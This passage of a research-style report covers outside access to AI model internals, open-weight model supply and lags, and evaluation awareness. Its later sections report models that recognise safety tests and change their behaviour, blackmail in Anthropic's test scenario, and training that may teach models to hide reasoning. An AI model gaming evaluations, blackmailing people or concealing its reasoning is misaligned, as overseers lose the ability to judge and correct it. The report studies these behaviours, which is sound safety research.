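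A company can also tighten the terms after the announcement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project, so Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them. Mowshowitz had already complained that the four arrangements fell short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access, though he praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for doing it at all.

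Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled standard for what embedded evaluators should be able to see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such work over five years, so the number of people involved could grow quickly. For now, METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each. Researchers without this kind of access, such as doctoral students, still cannot test their ideas about Claude's attention heads.

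### A legal right for regulators

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, even if the company hasn't volunteered access. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission or its experts would choose the questions within the purposes the law allows, such as checking compliance or investigating a serious risk. University researchers can't use the law to demand access for their own projects.

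Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, promise free access to a number of independent evaluators, who can test the most capable version of a model on the market and read its chains of thought. The companies assess the evaluators' applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. This gives evaluators more freedom to publish than the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the promised access doesn't specifically include activations, so a company could probably keep its promise without allowing any of the experiments that interpretability researchers want to run.

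The law may eventually matter more than the company pilots because a regulator can require access, but it would mainly help people who are checking a company for the Commission. Outsiders therefore still lack a service for studying closed models, except for a small but growing group chosen by companies or regulators.

### What outsiders can afford to train

Outsiders wouldn't need company releases if they could train capable models themselves. Ai2 has come closest among nonprofits, and its largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Publicly funded projects have trained bigger models. In 2022 an international collaboration used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. Swiss universities and their national computing centre released Apertus, with 70 billion, in 2025. The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) trained a 180-billion-weight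 version of Falcon.

Size isn't the same as ability, though, and training a strong model takes much more computing power than most of these projects had. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for training. At the contract price that SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, that many hours would cost

$$30.84 \text{ million} \times \$2.35 \approx \$72 \text{ million}$$

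and at Sarı's median rental price of $3.92 an hour they would cost about $121 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

A single run of that size would use about half to four-fifths of Ai2's $152 million award from NSF and Nvidia. Better methods could now produce an equally good model for less money, but companies use the same methods to train better models. A nonprofit's training costs can therefore fall without it catching up to them.

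The limit on what outsiders can examine is therefore a shortage of money and computers, which governments could fix if they wanted to. A country could pay for a training run of this size, as Abu Dhabi did on a smaller scale. It would have to keep paying, since a model that is impressive at release will be mediocre two years later.

Researchers can answer some questions with a small, fully open model, but they usually need a more capable one to study how models plan long tasks or recognise when they are being tested.

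### Who supplies the open models

The CSET sample also shows whose models researchers used when they needed weights. The table groups its eight families by maker.

| Maker | Families | Papers that needed the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 and 3 | 108 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral | 66 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | 49 |
| Alibaba | Qwen and Qwen 1.5 | 17 |
| TII | Falcon | 12 |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 | 6 |

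TII is the only maker in the table that isn't a company, so companies supplied the model in 246 of 258 cases (95%). Companies also supplied a similar share of the models on Neuronpedia.

The CSET figure probably overstates the companies' share somewhat. Miller and colleagues chose families partly for their popularity and test scores, and they acknowledge that this excludes weaker models that researchers value for their training data or checkpoints. Pythia and Olmo are examples. But the argument is about capable models, and the choice of sample matters less for those.

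The mix of companies has changed. American companies made the models in 163 of the 258 cases, and Alibaba, the only Chinese maker in the sample, accounted for 7%. On Neuronpedia's 2026 list, Alibaba's share was 30%. A count of papers and a list of hosted models aren't directly comparable, and Miller and colleagues had to relax their criteria to include both Qwen families. But the three largest models in the vLLM-Lens tests all came from Chinese companies, which is consistent with this change.

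If every American company stopped releasing large models, researchers could keep using the weights they had already downloaded and study new models from China. But they would depend on a smaller group of companies, all under one government, which might want to restrict releases for its own reasons.

Some companies have already become more selective. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Alibaba released Qwen3 openly in many sizes but offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of that generation, only through its own services. Google has similarly kept its more capable Gemini models closed all along while releasing Gemma openly. OpenAI moved in the other direction in 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

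Companies in general are not pulling back from releasing models, but they often keep their best model private and release a smaller one. This affects research more than you would expect from counting releases. A researcher who just wants a good model to study can switch from Llama to Qwen if Meta stops publishing, but studying Qwen won't explain why Claude answered an English question in Russian.

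### From released weights to usable tools

The four premises largely hold, so outsiders can rarely study a capable model's internals unless the company releases it. They also need tools that work on that model, and how long those take to arrive depends a lot on the tool.

Software for studying a new model can be ready almost at once. Researchers can often use nnsight as soon as Hugging Face's library supports the model, and TransformerLens 3 needs only an adapter. With enough GPUs, they could be patching activations or training a probe within days.

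Dictionaries take longer. The table gives an early public release for each of four models. Someone may have posted a smaller one sooner.

| Model | Weights released | Dictionaries released | Delay | Builder | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months | Fudan University | All 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | January 2025 | 1 month | Goodfire | 1 |
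| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) | January 2025 | April 2025 | 3 months | Goodfire | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | Google DeepMind | All |

Google DeepMind's dictionaries for its own model took the longest to appear, but that release was also by far the largest. Goodfire released dictionaries for the two biggest models quickly because it covered only one layer of each. Four examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that covering a large model completely takes most of a year, if anyone does it at all.

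The Gemma 3 dictionaries came out nine months after the model, and Google released Gemma 4 less than four months later. Researchers therefore had only a short time to use the full set while Gemma 3 was still Google's latest open model.

A lack of computing power can delay research for much longer than missing dictionaries can. Bau estimated in 2024 that most academics could not, in practice, work with models of more than about 100 billion weights, even when anyone could download them. NDIF exists to fix this, but the largest language models on its list are Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, and DeepSeek R1, from January 2025. Academics who rely on that list for their largest models are therefore using ones about two years old, although companies have since released newer and larger ones.

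Researchers also leave available models unused. Most of the recent papers in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey studied weak models when much stronger open ones existed. Another company release would have made no difference to those projects. The researchers needed hardware, easier software or a reason to stop using GPT-2, all of which companies control far less tightly than the weights of their best models.

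## Do findings on open models hold for closed ones?

Outside researchers mostly study open models, but many of the systems people most want to understand, such as Claude and GPT, are closed. How much this matters depends on how similar the models are inside. If Gemma and Claude handle a task in the same way, a researcher who understands Gemma has learned something about Claude, and she loses little by not having Claude's weights. But if an important behaviour appears only in models larger than the released ones, or results from one company's training, she could study every released model and still miss it.

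A method used on an open model can also work on a closed one, even when the findings don't carry over. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL by adding a vector to its activations. Anthropic later used the same basic technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it treat a test as a real conversation. This shows that steering works on both models, but not that they are similar in many other ways.

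### Mechanisms found in several models

The induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns, is probably the best-known mechanism found in models of very different sizes. If a text has mentioned "Bryce Meyer" and the word "Bryce" appears again, the head attends to the word that followed it the first time and raises the score for "Meyer" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021 in tiny models with two layers and no feed-forward parts.

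A year later, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in 34 language models with up to 13 billion weights, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They gave the models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, so grammar and meaning couldn't help. They measured how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the one that had followed it earlier. Models with at least two layers developed induction heads early in training, around the time they got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The team had strong causal evidence that the heads produced this improvement in the smallest models, but mostly correlational evidence in the larger ones.

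This is good evidence that a mechanism found in small models can also exist in larger ones. But copying a pattern is a basic skill that helps with almost any text, so we would expect most models to learn it. We can learn less from this result about how models deceive people or plan long tasks.

Individual neurons are much less consistent. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each and calculated how closely every neuron's activity matched that of every neuron in the other copies. Only 1–5% of neurons had a consistent match. The models may have had more in common than this suggests, because a model can store a feature as a direction spread over many neurons.

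### One distinction in six open models

Comparing models from different makers is harder because their activations can differ in length, and an individual number in one model's activations has no counterpart in the other's. Researchers can instead check whether the same procedure finds the same distinction in each model.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used, matters for safety. Apollo Research (2026) warns that it could make evaluations unreliable if nobody addresses it.

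Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in six open models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer $\ell$, they averaged the differences between the activations:

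$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\right)$$

Here $a_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of prompt $x$. The vector $v_\ell$ points from "test" towards "real user", so the team could score any other prompt by how far its activation lay in that direction.

They then scored questions from MASK, a test of honesty, and messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen real message would score higher than a randomly chosen test question. Guessing gives 0.5, and each model's best layer reached more than 0.7. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had already reported that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

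These results suggest that the distinction is common, but 0.7 is a modest score, and some layers did worse than chance. Test questions also differ from real messages in style. In the Nemotron model, the last-token score was well above chance only in the earliest layers, so the probe may have been responding partly to wording. Random directions didn't separate the prompts in the same way, so a general quirk of the activations is unlikely to explain the result.

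The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer showed awareness of being tested.

| Model | Answers with any sign of awareness | Answers with a clear sign |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.3% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 6.1% | 0.1% |
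| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The strongest correlation in any layer of any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But when the team pushed activations towards the "test" side, three models mentioned tests more often, so the probe's direction can influence what a model writes.

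Researchers have also used an open model's activations to learn about closed models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a study by Xiong and colleagues (2025), who trained a probe on a Llama model with 70 billion weights to score how much a prompt looked like a test. They rewrote prompts to look more like ordinary messages, then gave both versions to other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. With the rewritten prompts, deception fell by about 25% and honesty rose by about 13% on average.

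The Llama probe was therefore useful for studying closed models, even though nobody had looked inside them. But the rewriting also made prompts shorter and less structured, and those changes could have affected the answers. The rewriting affected larger models more and barely affected a GPT model with 20 billion weights, so someone who tested only that model would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered.

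### Behaviour that smaller models don't show

The strongest evidence against relying on small models comes from a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) study (Read et al., 2026) that was one reason the institute built its fast library for large models. The researchers tested open models in situations that tempt an AI to misbehave, including Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a model working as an assistant has the chance to blackmail someone. They compared runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test with runs in which it didn't.

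GLM-5, with about 745 billion weights, showed signs of evaluation gaming, or behaving differently because it suspected a test. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion weights, showed awareness of being tested but no clear gaming. It mentioned a possible test in roughly a quarter of the blackmail runs, but was about as likely to blackmail someone whether or not it mentioned one. Read and colleagues didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models.

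Sorting runs by what the model wrote could hide an effect of suspicion. If Kimi also suspected a test in the runs where it didn't mention one, any effect would appear in both groups, and they would behave alike. Heidari and colleagues' results make this a real concern, since a model can represent the distinction without writing about it. They also suggest that smaller models may lack the behaviour and not the underlying distinction.

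Size may not be the main cause of the difference, because GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 also had different makers and training from many smaller models. In the table above, the larger Olmo model showed signs of awareness about twice as often as the smaller one, but the two Qwen models were almost equal, and the largest model of all had the lowest rate. A review of the subject, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, cites research in which the awareness measured by probes grew with model size according to a power law:

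$$A = c N^{k}$$

Here $A$ is the measured awareness, $N$ is the number of weights, and $c$ and $k$ are constants that researchers estimate from the data. If the formula holds, they could measure $A$ in several small models and predict it for a larger one. But predicting how well a model can distinguish tests from real use wouldn't show what it does with that ability.

Models of similar ability can also behave quite differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1. The two models' overall scores on a broad index of AI ability are 151.6 and 149.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

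The order is also the reverse of what Read and colleagues' results might suggest, since they found gaming in an earlier GLM but not clearly in an earlier Kimi. The tests differed, so we can't say either family changed. But if researchers can't safely assume that a result for Kimi K2.5 applies to Kimi K2.6, they have even less reason to assume it applies to Claude.

### What a company's training adds

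Both open and closed models seem to become more aware of tests during post-training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, in one set of artificial scenarios, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over post-training. Anthropic found that these scenarios were very similar to ones it had used in training.

Outsiders can see a weaker version of this pattern in Olmo 3, because Ai2 released checkpoints from each stage. For the 32-billion-weight model, Heidari and colleagues found some sign of awareness in 0.9% of answers before post-training, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. In the 7-billion-weight model, the rate rose after supervised fine-tuning but did not rise steadily after that.

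The checkpoints also let the team compare directions inside the model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The "real user" direction in the 32-billion-weight base model had a similarity of 0.83 to the later ones (0.72 for the smaller model). From fine-tuning onwards, the directions were nearly identical, with similarities of at least 0.998. Most of the change therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning. This suggests when a company might look for the same change in its own model, though only the company can check whether it happened then.

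Some training is harder to learn about from open models. According to the same review, Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 against their written reasoning in about 7.8% of training episodes. Rewards in those episodes could depend on what the model wrote while reasoning, which may teach it to leave out thoughts that would score badly.

Anthropic's probes then found some form of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural tests of Mythos, mostly where the model hadn't mentioned it. The accident may not be the cause, since Lindsey reported that newer Claude models have also become better at reasoning silently. Outsiders could deliberately train Olmo against its own reasoning and see whether it learns to hide its suspicions. If it did, that would show the explanation is possible, but not that it's what happened to Mythos.

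### How far open models lag behind

If a behaviour depends mainly on general ability, outsiders can study it once open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that this takes about four months. It combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day $t$ from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent day $s$ on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better:

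$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \max\{\, s : P(\text{open}_t > \text{best}_s) \ge 0.05 \,\}$$

To estimate the probability $P$, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. The rule favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of the resamples. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

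The two rules can give different results for Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the stricter rule Kimi hadn't caught up with it. But the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap a lot, so under the looser rule they could count as equal. Over the whole period, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

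Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags for narrower skills, including about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February 2026 on short cybersecurity tasks and one from November 2025 on longer tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

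| Source | Skill | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, on GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

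It isn't clear whether the gap is widening. Epoch's general estimate rose by a month, but the earlier figure averages over almost three years of data and the later one over only five months. AISI's range for cybersecurity has narrowed from the 6–10 months it found in earlier tests. Kimi K3 has since overtaken GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it is still far behind the leading American models.

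Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers put more effort into raising scores on public tests. AI companies also don't always release their best models, and Epoch can only measure models with enough public results.

For interpretability, the practical delay is longer. The open models closest to the frontier are often too large for most academics to run easily. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year. A full set of dictionaries can add several months, as it did for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. A researcher with one GPU may therefore be studying abilities that closed models had a year or more ago. That delay is tolerable for research on how models work in general, but too long for checking a closed model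 before people rely on it.

An open model that matches a closed one in ability may still work differently inside. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. A distilled model might also pick up a closed model's habits, such as remarking that a situation looks like a test, without the reasoning that produced them. Researchers then couldn't assume that similar text from the two models came from similar mechanisms.

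### Repeating Anthropic's experiments on open models

Outsiders can test a company's methods on open models, and sometimes they find problems that also affect its claims about closed ones. Anthropic's method for suppressing evaluation awareness raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, and the company used a similar approach on Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's Model Transparency team then tested the method on GLM-5, an open model, using the blackmail scenario.

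*UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary by Smith, describes how the team tested steering vectors on GLM-5. The team made vectors from the difference between prompts about tests and prompts about real use, as Anthropic had done. As controls, it used vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing. In one pair, a woman put a book on the top shelf in one sentence and on the bottom shelf in the other. The team added each vector at every layer and checked that the model could still do mathematics and use software tools.

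The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one of the vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness. The model typically resorted to blackmail when pushed towards "bottom shelf", but when pushed towards "top shelf" it never did, and it often said that it was in a test.

This weakens the simplest reading of Anthropic's result, which is that Claude behaved worse because it no longer recognised the test. Adding any large vector may disturb a model enough to change its behaviour. The AISI team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real evaluation gaming, but wanted more work before anyone relied on them. Outsiders could discover the problem because GLM-5's weights are public, but they can't add the bookshelf vector to Claude to see how much of the 8% it reproduces.

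Researchers can also test the method by building a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* did this by training a language model on documents about itself, including some that described it using Python type hints (optional labels in code) during tests but not in real use. A steering vector could then make the model behave during a test as though it were in real use. The researchers knew what that behaviour should look like, whereas nobody knows for certain how Claude would behave if it didn't suspect a test. But a habit that researchers trained in on purpose may be easier to bring out than one that arose by itself.

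Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which put activations into words, are a more encouraging case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models that explained 60–80% of the variation in the models' activations. The NLA for the open model Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, reached 71%, so the method works about as well on that model by this measure. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time. Together, these results are good evidence that NLAs don't depend on something peculiar to Claude.

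The findings about Claude are harder to confirm. For example, Anthropic used attribution graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned ahead when writing a rhyming couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot. By the end of the first line, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA, which also described a plan to end with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to describe a mouse instead, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This removed "rabbit" from the rhyme about half the time, and the model most often used "mouse" or "house" in its place.

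The result held for two Claude models and two quite different tools, so a fault in one tool is unlikely to explain it. But Anthropic built the models and the tools and ran both experiments. An outsider can give the same couplet to Gemma or Llama and make the same edit with a public NLA. Success would show that planning rhymes isn't unique to Claude, but failure could mean either that Anthropic was wrong or that the open model doesn't plan its rhymes.

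The same difficulty affects NLA evidence of evaluation awareness, which Anthropic used in its safety tests of Opus 4.6. Even Anthropic can't directly observe what the model believes, so it checked whether the NLA's explanations changed as expected. They mentioned tests more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the team made the test prompts more realistic. Outsiders could run both checks on Llama 3.3 70B, using its public NLA and a collection of real chats. They would learn whether NLAs can detect evaluation awareness in another model, but would still have to trust Anthropic about how often NLAs detected it in Claude.
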